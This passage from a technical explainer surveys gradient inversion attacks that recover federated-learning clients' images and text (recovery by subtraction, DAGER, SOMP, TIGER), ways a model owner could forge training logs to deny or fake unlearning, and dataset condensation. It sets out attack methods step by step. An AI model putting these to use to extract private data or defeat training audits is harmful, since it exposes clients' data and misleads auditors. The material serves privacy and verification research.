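Only the 6 in the last column is a real example. The 4.25 looks plausible, since it lies between the other inputs, but it is a mixture. Suppose for now that the attacker can tell that 6 is genuine. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

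1. Run x = 6 through a copy of the network. It activates all three units and contributes 18 to each weight gradient and 3 to each bias gradient.
2. Subtract these amounts. Unit 2 is left with a weight gradient of −3 and a bias gradient of −1, and their ratio is 3. Unit 3 is left with −1 and 1, which is still a mixture.
3. Subtract the contribution of x = 3, which is −3 and −1. Unit 3 is left with 2 and 2, and their ratio is 1.

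The attacker has now recovered the whole batch. No unit could have isolated x = 3 while both other examples were present, because 3 lies between them. Subtraction makes such examples recoverable by removing the ones around them.

In a classifier, the attacker must also find each example's label, because the example's contribution to the gradient depends on it. The attacker tries every possible label and computes the bias gradient the recovered example would produce with each. If the example is genuine, the right label reproduces the observed bias gradient. A mixture should fit no label, so the same calculation also tests whether a candidate is genuine. Subtracting a mixture would corrupt everything the attacker recovered afterwards.

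Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 units in the first layer. The table shows the average share of the batch that a passive server recovered.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
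| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| Phone sensor readings (HARUS) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Recovery drops sharply as the batch grows because the process stops once every remaining unit has at least two unrecovered examples. In one run with a batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive passes, then stopped with 195 unrecovered.

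The process also needs some units that very few examples activate. Real photographs have a lot in common, so some units respond to almost all of them and others only to unusual ones. If every example instead activated each unit with a probability of one half, independently of the others, the chance that exactly one example in a batch of 100 would activate a given unit would be about 1 in 10²⁸. The attack recovers unusual examples first, which were mostly dark images in the photographs tested, so a client with unusual data is at more risk than the average recovery rate suggests.

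An active server can keep the process going longer by changing the biases. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi based their choice of biases on Luby transform codes, which recover a message from overlapping pieces in a similar way. Many of the pieces in these codes combine only a few parts of the message, while some combine more. The server used a batch of similar data to set biases that imitate this pattern, and it recovered every example from batches of 512 phone sensor readings.

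The passive results come from favourable conditions. The experiments used first-layer weights at their random starting values, although the paper's abstract refers to an honestly trained network. Training changes these weights, and the experiments don't show how many units would still be active for only one example afterward. The computations also used 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than those used in most training. The first layer must also be fully connected, whereas most image networks begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights all over the image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers to future work.

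### Testing which words a gradient contains

An attacker can recover text by a different method, because a model's vocabulary is finite. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is called the embedding dimension. The attacker can check whether each token in the vocabulary could have contributed to the gradient.

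*DAGER* (2024) recovers text exactly from the gradient of one weight matrix in the first attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than each embedding has numbers, the columns normally have the same span (the set of all their weighted sums) as the batch's embeddings. The embedding of every token in the batch then lies in this span, and the embeddings of other tokens are very unlikely to.

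For example, suppose each embedding has three numbers and the batch contains two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In every weighted sum of these, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. From a gradient with columns (2, −1, 3) and (1, 1, 3), the attacker can work out this rule without knowing the tokens. The attacker then checks each embedding in the vocabulary against the rule. The embedding (1, 0, 2) passes, but (1, 2, 1) fails because its third number would have to be 4.

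If the batch also contained a token with embedding (1, 2, 1), the three embeddings would span the whole three-dimensional space. Every vector would be a weighted sum of them, so the entire vocabulary would pass the test. The test therefore fails when the number of tokens with linearly independent embeddings reaches the embedding dimension. GPT-2's smallest version has 768 dimensions, which 64 texts of 12 tokens each can fill. LLaMa-2's 7-billion-parameter version has 4,096.

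DAGER uses the second attention layer to put the tokens in sequence, because the first test does not reveal their order. In decoder models such as GPT-2, each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attack can extend a text one token at a time, keeping an extension only if its representation lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. In one batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens, the first layer's test narrowed about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second layer's test identified the 32 correct ones.

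The researchers measured success by ROUGE-1, which compares the words in a reconstruction with those in the original on a scale up to 100. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, DAGER scored 98.0 against GPT-2 with batches of 32, but only 2.8 with batches of 64. Against LLaMa-2 it scored 97.9 with batches of 64 and 99.7 with batches of 128. Larger models can leak more text because their embeddings have more dimensions, which lets the test work on larger batches.

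Encoder models such as BERT are harder to attack because every position depends on the whole text, so the attack has to try complete sequences instead of checking a text piece by piece. The attack's score on film reviews fell from 100 for a single text to 37.1 for batches of eight.

The proof that wrong tokens fail the test assumes that embeddings are random vectors, but a model's embeddings are set by training. The experiments suggest that this makes little difference in practice. A token that wasn't in the batch could still lie in the span by accident, as (1, 1, 3) would in the example above, so passing the test is strong evidence, but not proof, that a token was in the batch.

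### Longer texts and imperfect gradients

Batches of long documents quickly use up the available dimensions. Sixteen film reviews of 512 tokens each contain 8,192 tokens, twice LLaMa-2's embedding dimension. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, attack such batches by looking for whole texts that explain the gradient together. Their method has three stages:

1. Score each token in the vocabulary using separate parts of the attention layer's gradient, and keep the most plausible ones.
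2. Assemble candidate texts from these tokens, preferring texts that fit the gradient and read fluently.
3. Compute the gradient of each candidate text, and pick a small set whose weighted sum is close to the observed gradient.

The last stage resembles recovery by subtraction. It picks the candidate text whose gradient aligns most closely with what remains of the observed gradient, recalculates the weights of all the texts chosen so far, subtracts their contribution and repeats. Unlike the method of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, it may subtract texts that are only partly correct.

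Li and Li tested it on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, with batches of 16 film reviews from the site IMDB. Their method scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L, which also rewards correct word order, while DAGER scored 31.6. On short sentences, the gap was much smaller (89.7 against 84.8). Removing the third stage reduced the scores more than any other change. However, Li and Li offer no guarantee of recovery, and the preference for fluent text can make a wrong word look right, just as image priors can make wrong details in a picture look right.

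DAGER accepts a token only if it lies very close to the span, so small gradient errors from rounding or noise make it reject correct tokens. The *TIGER* attack, which Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues published in June 2026, instead minimises the distance to the span. It starts from random embeddings and adjusts them until their representations in the first 15 layers lie close to the spans of those layers' gradients. It then looks up the nearest real token.

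Kalikman and colleagues compared DAGER and TIGER on texts of 16 tokens, using Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. Without noise, DAGER scored 93.7 on single texts and TIGER 98.8. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each gradient entry reduced DAGER's score to zero, while TIGER still scored 97.4. With a hundred times as much noise, TIGER scored 71.1 on single texts but only 19.4 on batches of eight. Noise at these levels had little effect on how well the model learned, but a client could not rely on it to protect its text.

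Even storing gradients in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, reduced DAGER's score to zero, while TIGER's fell only from 99.1 to 94.5 on batches of four. Most of the information was still in the gradient, so DAGER's failure came from its strict cutoff. TIGER also improved on earlier results for encoder models, scoring 60.3 on batches of 16 texts, though it often recovered the right words in the wrong order. It is still limited by the number of dimensions, because once the span fills the whole space, every embedding is at distance zero from it.

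### What a certificate of correctness proves

A certificate of correctness is a calculation that shows a recovered example is genuine without comparing it to the original. Diana and colleagues give the strongest certificate for their verifiable attack. They prove that if a slice passes their test, the attack has separated its records with probability 1, and the division then returns each record's exact features.

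The proof assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two records such as (1, 2) and (2, 4) break this assumption if they fall in the same slice. Every mixture of them lies on the same line, so the test would treat them as a single record and could certify a record that nobody had, such as (1.5, 3). Two identical records would also count as one, but with the correct features. Identical rows are common in tables with few columns, so an attacker could recover the right values and still miscount the people who share them.

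The proof also requires the first layer to be fully connected, with biases and ReLU units, and the server to control the layers after it so that every record passes through them in the same way. If the attacked layer comes later in the network, the division returns the outputs of earlier layers, not the client's data. A client that inspected the model could notice that all the units in the first layer have the same weights.

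The test used by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi needs no control over the model, but it has weaker support. They argue that no label will make a mixture fit the observed bias gradient, but they prove only that two different labels will almost never fit equally well. The argument is reasonable for a classifier, where a mixture would have to match one of a limited number of values by chance. It would fail in the three-unit example above, where labels can be any number, because some label would make 7.5 or 4.25 fit just as well as 6.

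These certificates offer limited help to the verifier of a training log. The verifiable attack uses about a dozen gradients of the same data, computed with parameters that the server chose, whereas a log contains one gradient per step, computed with parameters that the trainer produced. Recovery by subtraction works with a single gradient, but its test relies on the assumption that mixtures fit only by chance. That is reasonable for a client with ordinary data, but a forger could search for a mixture that passes. The forger's substitute batch would still have to match the rest of the gradient.

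## The case that different data can leave the same training log

Gradient inversion tries to recover the batch that produced a gradient. A model's owner already has the data and the training log, but an owner who wants to hide one example must find other data that would produce the same checkpoints. Thudi and colleagues argued in 2021 that such data commonly exists, so an owner cannot use a log to prove that a model never learned from a particular example.

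### Valid logs and forging maps

For Thudi and colleagues, a log is valid if every step satisfies

distance(next checkpoint, update(checkpoint, batch)) ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance and "update" is the training rule that turns one checkpoint into the next. A forging map turns a log for one dataset into a valid log for another. It keeps every checkpoint and changes only the batches. The original log must be exact, while the forged one may be off by up to ε at each step. In the case that matters for unlearning, the second dataset is the first one without the disputed example.

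In the two-parameter model, the logged step went from the checkpoint (1, 0) to (1.05, 0.1), and a substitute batch with the examples x = 0, right answer 1, and x = 1, right answer 2, reproduced it exactly. Suppose the forger doesn't have the second example, and the closest one available is x = 1 with right answer 2.1. The average gradient is then (−0.55, −1.05) instead of (−0.5, −1), and the new checkpoint is (1.055, 0.105). The forging error is about 0.007, so a verifier would accept the step with a tolerance of 0.01 but reject it with a tolerance of 0.001.

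These errors do not build up along the log. The verifier loads the logged checkpoint before each step, so a poor match at step 499 does not affect the check at step 500. The forger also has to change only the batches that contain the disputed example, which means 20 batches if the trainer used it once in each of 20 passes through the data. Thudi and colleagues point out that training logs were designed to expose a thief, who has only the finished model and would have to invent its whole history. A dishonest owner already has that history and needs to edit only a small part of it.

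Some forgeries are trivial. If two people contributed identical photographs, the owner can swap one for the other without changing any gradient. Similar data can also work. If moving the data by some distance changes the update by at most L times that distance, any data within ε/L of the original will pass. The main theorem holds even when individual examples are not alike.

### Why large batches have similar gradients

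Two polls of 10,000 people usually agree more closely than two polls of 100, even if nobody takes part in both. The same is true of batches. Let σ² be the variance of a single example's gradient, added up over all the parameters. Averaging b independent examples divides this variance by b, and the difference between two independent averages has twice the variance of one. This gives

expected squared distance between two batch gradients = 2σ² ÷ b

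With σ = 1 and batches of 100, the typical distance between the gradients is √0.02, or about 0.14. A learning rate of 0.01 turns this into a gap of about 0.0014 between the parameters. The gap shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so a gap of 10⁻⁷ would require batches of about 2 × 10¹⁰ examples, over 300,000 times the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

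This calculation assumes that the forger replaces the whole batch at random, without searching for a good match. Replacing only the disputed example is much easier, because the other examples contribute the same amount as before. The gap is then proportional to 1/b instead of 1/√b.

| Batch size | Typical gap, whole batch replaced | Typical gap, one example replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.00014 |
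| 1,000 | 0.00045 | 0.000014 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0000014 |

When one example is replaced, the batch needs about 140,000 examples to bring the gap down to 10⁻⁷. Dixit and colleagues argue that close matches are otherwise rare, but they accept that any replacement for a single example will pass a fixed tolerance if the batch is large enough.

The substitute batch doesn't have to be the same size as the original. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a proposed system for verifying unlearning, defines forging without that requirement. But a larger random batch helps very little, because its average gradient would be close to the average for all data, while the original batch's gradient would still be about σ/√b away from that average.

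Thudi and colleagues use the convergence of averages to bound the probability that a training step can be forged. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a batch gradient lies at least r away from the average for all data is at most σ²/(b·r²). Two batches that both lie within r of that average are within 2r of each other. With σ = 1, b = 10,000 and r = 0.1, the chance that the original batch lies too far away is at most 1%, and a forger with many substitute batches will almost certainly have one that is close enough. A given step can therefore be forged with a probability of about 99% or more, with a forging error of at most 0.002 at a learning rate of 0.01. If an example appears in 20 steps, multiplying the probabilities gives about an 82% chance that all 20 can be forged.

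The full theorem covers every step of every log that the first dataset could produce, so its guarantee is weaker for longer training runs. For any fixed number and length of logs and any tolerance above zero, the probability approaches 1 as the batch size grows.

Another theorem applies if the owner can choose the batch size and keep drawing new examples from the same source indefinitely. Almost every dataset is then part of a larger one that entirely different data can forge. The result covers the larger dataset, not the one the owner started with. An owner who has already trained with batches of 100 cannot use it, because the checkpoints reflect those batches. The theorem also assumes that any particular example has zero probability of being drawn, which ensures that the substitute data doesn't include the original. Suliman and colleagues object that nobody can keep sampling forever and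 that there are only finitely many digital images.

### Searching for a substitute batch

To test forging on a real network, Thudi and colleagues adapted a method for steering training by choosing the order of the data. For each step that used the disputed example, the search has three stages:

1. Draw a random pool of examples from the dataset, without the disputed one.
2. Draw many candidate batches from the pool.
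3. Apply the update rule to each candidate from the logged checkpoint, and keep the one that lands closest to the next checkpoint.

They ran the search on LeNet-5, a small image network with about 60,000 parameters, which they had trained on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01. In 100 trials with batches of 1,000, the forging error was around 10⁻⁶, not counting hardware noise. Batch size had the largest effect on the error, which fell by several orders of magnitude as batches grew to 1,000 examples, and more slowly after that. A larger pool reduced the error slightly. Swapping individual examples in and out of the best batch also reduced it slightly, but the improvement levelled off after fewer than 10 swaps. Even with a pool of only 1,000 digits, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

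An error of 10⁻⁶ is hundreds of times smaller than the table's 0.00045 for batches of this size. The search probably accounts for only a small part of the difference. If gradients vary in k independent directions, halving the smallest gap takes roughly 2ᵏ times as many candidates, or about a million times as many when k is 20. Kong and colleagues, who later used a similar search, saw no significant improvement when they doubled the number of candidates from 200 to 400.

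A more likely explanation is that σ is far below 1 in a trained model. An example that the model already handles well has a small gradient, so another such example can easily replace it. When Suliman and colleagues replaced single examples, the forging error was smaller for examples on which the model had lower loss. Their search often found no good substitute for examples that the model handled badly, including many early in training. An owner has to replace every appearance of an example, so the forgery fails if even one appearance has no good substitute.

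The search takes less computation than retraining if the owner needs to remove only one example. With 20 passes through the data and 200 candidates for each step, the search computes 4,000 batch gradients, while retraining on MNIST with batches of 100 computes 12,000. If the owner forges each example separately, the computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, so forging three takes as many gradients as retraining. A dishonest owner might still prefer forging, because it leaves the model unchanged.

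### The argument about unlearning

Under a common definition of approximate unlearning, a model has unlearned an example if its parameters are close to ones that training without the example could have produced. Thudi and colleagues object that forging makes this definition contradict itself. If a forging map can remove the example from the log, training without it could have produced the original parameters, within the tolerance. The model's owner then meets the definition without doing anything, and the same model counts as having both learned and unlearned the example.

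Thudi and colleagues show that an owner also cannot prove exact unlearning with the log of the new training run, because the owner can forge such a log from the old one. They conclude that only the procedure can define unlearning, not the final parameters or the checkpoints. According to the published abstract, an owner's only auditable claim is to have used an algorithm "designed to allow for external scrutiny during an audit".

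The argument depends on what "could have produced" means. Thudi and colleagues count a model as obtainable from a dataset if any valid log leads to it, however the trainer chose the batches. Honest training draws batches at random, so retraining might almost never produce a model that some particular sequence of batches can reach. Stricter definitions therefore require unlearning to produce each possible model about as often as retraining would. Thudi and colleagues reply that a trainer could skew the choice of batches until the two distributions match. This doesn't refute the stricter definitions for a trainer who does sample at random, but the checkpoints don't show whether the trainer did, so an auditor would still have to check the procedure.

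Forging a log lets a model's owner claim it was trained on different data, but doesn't change the model itself. If a language model has memorised someone's phone number, a user may still be able to extract it after the owner has forged the log. Forging is easiest for examples whose gradients resemble those of other data, and these examples probably changed the model least. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a training run that is easy to forge may reveal less about individual examples, but they leave the question to later research.

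Retraining remains a common standard for unlearning. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues write in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that unlearning often tries to imitate "perfect retraining". Their criticism of this standard is different and concerns people whose data stays in the model.

### From "nearly the same" to "the same"

Thudi and colleagues sometimes treat nearly equal values as equal. They write that two datasets can give arbitrarily similar parameters, "which for finite floating point storage means identically the same". Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two values that are close enough usually round to the same stored number.

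Large batches don't bring the parameters nearly close enough for the checkpoints to be identical. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.05 are about 4 × 10⁻⁹ apart. A gap of 0.0014, spread evenly over LeNet-5's 61,706 parameters, is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ for each, roughly 1,500 times that spacing. Even if each parameter's gap were only a thousandth of the spacing, about 60 parameters would still round to different values. Reducing this to fewer than one parameter on average would take random batches of about 10¹⁸ examples, with σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. The forging errors of 10⁻⁶ in the experiments are also too large.

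The theorem covers any tolerance above zero, but not exact equality. The conclusion about unlearning depends on the stated assumption that rounding prevents the verifier from requiring a perfect match. That assumption fails for a run like OPEN-1B, which anyone can replay bit for bit.

The formal definitions also have different consequences for zero and positive tolerance. With zero tolerance, two datasets can forge each other exactly when they can produce the same sequences of checkpoints, so if B can replace A and C can replace B, then C can replace A. With a positive tolerance, each replacement may add error, so C may be too far from A to pass.

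Xue and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that a forged record with an error as low as 10⁻⁶ "can easily pass verification" because, they said, different datasets can produce the same sequence of parameters. The experiments show only that different datasets can produce nearly the same sequence. A near match is enough for the case against logs, but only if the verifier's tolerance is at least as large as the forging error.

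### Contesting a membership claim

Kong and colleagues studied whether model owners could use forged logs to rebut claims that a particular example was in the training data. They argue that a log without the disputed example would raise reasonable doubt in court, because the model owner only has to show that such a training run was possible. However, many privacy and copyright disputes are civil cases, in which a court usually decides which account is more likely.

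They wanted a forged log for every example in a dataset, which would be extremely slow with the original search, so their version reuses substitute batches. At each step, it splits the dataset into a few subsets and, for each subset, finds one good batch that avoids it. That batch is the substitute for every example in the subset. Groups of examples also share a log that omits all of them. With 50,000 examples, 200 candidates, five subsets and groups of 10, the number of batch gradients computed per training step falls from 10 million to 6,000.

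Kong and colleagues tested LeNet-5 on MNIST and two larger networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, all with batches of 100. They matched the substitute batches to the original run, then trained on them to rebuild each model, which came out slightly different from the original. They called a log valid if a membership attack gave the same answers for both models on the disputed example and on samples of other data. They could produce valid logs for at least 98.8% of MNIST examples and 87.8% of CIFAR-10 examples. Against the two attacks designed to make few false accusations, the figures were 99.9% and 95.7%.

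These percentages don't measure how many logs would pass a verifier's check. Kong and colleagues report that the original and rebuilt models were very close, but they did not set a tolerance that each step had to meet. The percentages also include examples that an attack never identified as training data, so the owner had nothing to refute. Cautious attacks identify few examples as training data, so their results will rarely differ between the two models, which may partly explain their higher figures.

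They also checked whether the forged batches used some examples suspiciously often. The examples appeared fairly evenly, more evenly than with some ordinary ways of drawing random batches. But a standard statistical test would still distinguish the forged batches from those drawn by either of the usual sampling methods. Kong and colleagues conjecture that some other legitimate implementation might produce the same pattern.

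The log contains all the other training data, so showing it to the accuser would violate other people's privacy. To avoid this, the owner would need a trusted third party or a cryptographic proof. The forged dataset is also smaller than the real one, so an accuser who knows the size of the original can reject it immediately.

Forging is hardest for outliers, which differ from everything else in the dataset. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, with a batch size of 1. The gradient for one example is

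(predicted probability − label) × input

Suppose a medical table has a column for a rare diagnosis, with a 1 for one patient and a 0 for everyone else. If the prediction for that patient is off by 0.8, the gradient has an entry of 0.8 for that column. Every other patient's gradient has a zero there, so substituting other patients' records cannot reproduce the 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01, the forging error is at least 0.008.

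In general, the mismatch is at least the size of the prediction error times the distance between the disputed input and the subspace containing all the others. This rules out an exact match, but a verifier that allows small mismatches might still accept the forgery. If the model predicts the patient's label almost perfectly, with an error of 0.001, the minimum forging error falls to 0.00001. Larger batches also lower the minimum. In a batch of 100, averaging divides the patient's gradient by 100, so the original minimum of 0.008 falls to 0.00008.

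Kong and colleagues conclude that membership inference is better at identifying unusual examples than at showing which ordinary ones a model was trained on. They warn that people who are poorly represented in a dataset, such as members of minority groups, remain exposed to membership inference. A model's owner would also find it hardest to deny having used these people's data.

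## Substitute data chosen to reproduce a gradient

A forger looks for data that reproduces one particular training step. Researchers have also searched for data with a chosen gradient for other reasons, such as shrinking a training set or replacing one that a company keeps secret. The substitute data can train a useful model even when its gradients only roughly match the intended ones. Such results are weak evidence that forging works, because a verifier compares every parameter after a single step.

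### Condensing a dataset

*Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) replaced large training sets with a few synthetic images per class. The same three researchers wrote *iDLG*, the attack that recovers labels from a gradient. Dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, uses a search similar to that of gradient inversion, but it aims to train new networks with less computation, not to recover the original images.

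The method alternates between adjusting the images and training a network on them:

1. Start a network with random parameters.
2. For each class, compute the gradient of a batch of real images and the gradient of the synthetic images at the current parameters.
3. Adjust the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer together.
4. Train the network on the synthetic images for a few steps, which changes its parameters.
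5. Go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, start again with new random parameters.

In symbols, the method looks for the synthetic set S that minimises

the average over random starts of Σₜ D(gradient of S at θₜ, gradient of the real data at θₜ)

where θₜ is the network's parameters in round t and D is the distance between two gradients. The sum over rounds and the 1,000 random starts are there because the images have to be useful throughout training and from any starting point. For D, Zhao and colleagues take 1 minus the cosine similarity for each unit's weights and add up the results.

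They then trained networks from scratch on the synthetic images and tested them on real ones. The table compares their accuracy with that of networks trained on random real images.

| Dataset | 1 synthetic image per class | 10 synthetic | 50 synthetic | 50 random real | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 70.5% | 82.3% | 83.6% | 82.5% | 93.5% |
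| House numbers (SVHN) | 31.2% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 70.9% | 95.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 28.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% | 43.4% | 84.8% |

On handwritten digits, 500 synthetic images did almost as well as 60,000 real ones. But 500 random real digits did nearly as well as the synthetic ones, so the task needs little data. On the small photographs, the synthetic images beat random real ones by about 10 percentage points but fell 31 points short of the full dataset.

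The images also worked for training networks other than the one used to produce them. A ResNet trained on one synthetic digit per class reached 90.0% accuracy, close to the original network's 91.7%. The two networks have different parameters, so their gradients cannot be compared entry by entry. The images look like typical examples of each class, and they work for other networks because those networks can learn the task from them.

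### Mismatches that build up

*Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) justifies the method by reasoning that training will follow the same path if the gradients match. In practice the gradients match only approximately, and a small error in one step changes the parameters at which the next step begins.

In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022), Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues therefore compared parameters after many training steps instead of gradients at a single step. They recorded training runs on real data, started a network from a recorded checkpoint, and trained it for a few steps on synthetic images. They then adjusted the images to bring the network closer to the checkpoint the real run had reached after many more steps. With 50 images per class, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 71.6%.

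Errors still build up when a network trains on synthetic images from start to finish. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing the Accumulated Trajectory Error to Improve Dataset Distillation*, break the gap between the synthetic and real runs into three parts:

new gap = old gap + error from starting in the wrong place + new matching error

"Minimizing the Accumulated Trajectory Error to Improve Dataset Distillation" compared networks trained on synthetic images for 50 passes with networks that started from a real-data checkpoint and trained on synthetic images for only two. The gap in test loss relative to training on real data was much larger after 50 passes. Making the synthetic images less sensitive to the weight errors that accumulate during training raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, with 50 images per class, from 47.7% to 50.7%.

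Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026) say in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* that matching gradients or training paths takes too much memory and computation for large datasets. They tested seven newer methods, most of which use image generators, on ImageNet-1K, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. With 50 images per class and ordinary labels, a ResNet-18 trained on the best synthetic set reached 39.3% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for random real photographs and 43.5% for the best selection of real photographs.

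Many papers report higher figures because they replace the ordinary labels with the detailed predictions of a network trained on the full dataset. With labels from one such network, the three figures were 60.4%, 60.6% and 61.0%, so much of the improvement comes from the labels. In the same tests, ten random photographs per class gave 9.3% with ordinary labels and 50.8% with extra labels from four trained networks.

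Models trained on synthetic data can match the accuracy of those trained on the full dataset if the synthetic set is large enough. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports no loss of accuracy on ImageNet-1K with 700 images per class, about half the original number, using labels from a trained network. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) reports 58.9% accuracy with 50 images per class.

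### Choosing and ordering ordinary examples

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary examples can also imitate a chosen gradient. A training step uses only the average gradient of its batch, so someone who chooses the examples can look for an ordinary batch whose average is close to the target. Thudi and colleagues based their search for forged batches on this idea.

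The order of the examples also matters, because each step changes the parameters at which the next gradient is computed. For example, the two-parameter model starts at w = 1 and b = 0 and trains on one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.1. If it trains on x = 2 with right answer 1 and then on x = 1 with right answer 4, it ends at (w, b) = (1.13, 0.23). In the opposite order, it ends at (0.92, 0.11).

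Shumailov and colleagues found that choosing and ordering unaltered examples could greatly change what a model learned. Data poisoning, or interfering with training data to change a model's behaviour, has used the same principle.

Some gradients cannot be reproduced by any batch. Suppose the second entry of every example's gradient is twice the first, as in (1, 2) or (3, 6). The same is then true of every average, so no batch can come closer to a target of (1, 1) than about 0.45. Shumailov and colleagues therefore require gradients to vary in every direction. A finite dataset often fails this condition. For example, the network that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 parameters, and the gradients of 60,000 digits cannot vary in that many independent directions. But a forger's target is easier to match than an arbitrary gradient, because the logged gradient is itself an average over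 ordinary data.

Shumailov and colleagues needed only rough matches, because later batches could make up for errors in earlier ones. A forger cannot rely on this, because the verifier checks each step separately.

### Public text in place of unknown training data

Companies often release a language model's parameters but not the data they used to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). If they also release the base model (the model before fine-tuning), anyone can subtract its parameters from those of the fine-tuned model. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to select public text that could replace the unknown data.

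For a model that classifies texts, their method, SELECT, works as follows:

1. Label each text in a public collection with the fine-tuned model's own prediction.
2. Compute each text's gradient at the base model and at several points on the straight line between the two models.
3. Pick texts one at a time so that their combined update points from the base model towards the fine-tuned one.
4. Train the base model on the chosen texts.

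The search uses combined updates because the texts with the best individual gradients tend to be similar. In a four-topic news classification task, picking texts by their individual gradients gave 48.0% accuracy, worse than picking them at random.

In the main tests, SELECT chose 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000. The table compares them with random texts from the same pool and with the 10,000 real fine-tuning examples. The last two rows give perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

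| Test | Random text | Selected text | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Perplexity, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Perplexity, Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The selection helped in every test, though guessing would give 50% accuracy on the film reviews. Some of the information came from the labels, since random Wikipedia passages labeled by the fine-tuned model were enough to reach 65.6% on news topics, where guessing gives 25%. Gradients were not always necessary. For the smaller Llama model, choosing the most predictable passages gave a perplexity of 2.63, almost the same as SELECT's 2.61.

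Morris and colleagues also measured the distance in meaning between the selected texts and the real ones. On the news task, the distance was 1.11 for random text and 1.07 for selected text. A selection made up entirely of real training examples would have scored 0.685 rather than zero, because it would contain only part of the training set. SELECT had found text that affected the model similarly to the original documents but was hardly closer to them in meaning than random text was. It could not have found the documents themselves, since the pool didn't contain them.

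In another experiment, Morris and colleagues added the real training data to the pool. The selection came closer to the original dataset as the real data's share of the pool grew, and they suggest that an attacker may be able to locate leaked training data this way. A random selection would also contain more of the real documents as their share grew, so this trend alone doesn't show that the gradients identified them.

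### Equal effect and equal gradient

Two datasets have an equal effect if they train models that behave alike. They have an equal gradient at a checkpoint if they produce the same next step from it. Neither property implies the other, as the two-parameter model shows. The model again starts at (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, and each row of the table gives a different batch it could train on.

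| Batch | After one step | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original: x = 2, answer 1; x = 1, answer 4 | (1.05, 0.1) | (−3, 7) |
| Equal effect: x = 0, answer 7; x = 1, answer 4 | (1.15, 0.5) | (−3, 7) |
| Equal gradient: x = 0.5, answer 1.5 | (1.05, 0.1) | (1.4, 0.8) |

Training on the equal-effect batch produces exactly the same final model as training on the original batch, because the examples in both lie on the same straight line. But the first step ends 0.41 away from the logged checkpoint, so a verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 would reject it. The equal-gradient batch matches that checkpoint exactly and passes, but further training on it produces a quite different model.

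In larger networks, it is even easier for different data to have the same effect without producing the same gradient, since many different sets of parameters can give similar accuracy. A test score is only one or a few numbers, while a verifier's check depends on every parameter. SELECT uses only the gradient of the model's last layer, compressed to 4,096 numbers, so two texts could match on those numbers and still change the other layers differently.

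Agreement in direction is also a loose standard. Suppose two gradients have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. The distance between them is √(2 × 0.01), or about 0.14, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives a forging error of 0.0014. To reduce the error to 10⁻⁷, the cosine similarity would have to be within 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of 1. Even two gradients that point in the same direction give different checkpoints if one is longer, and the distance measure that Zhao and colleagues minimise ignores length.

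Condensation also lets pixels take any value, while a log has to list valid images. The method of Cazenavette and colleagues replaces many real steps with a few synthetic ones, so most checkpoints in a real log would have no counterpart in the synthetic run.

Condensation's poor results on harder datasets are equally weak evidence against forging. A condensed set has to work from any starting point and throughout training, whereas a forger knows the exact checkpoint and can choose a new batch for each step. The errors that Du and colleagues describe also don't accumulate along a forged log.

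## The case that forged data can be detected

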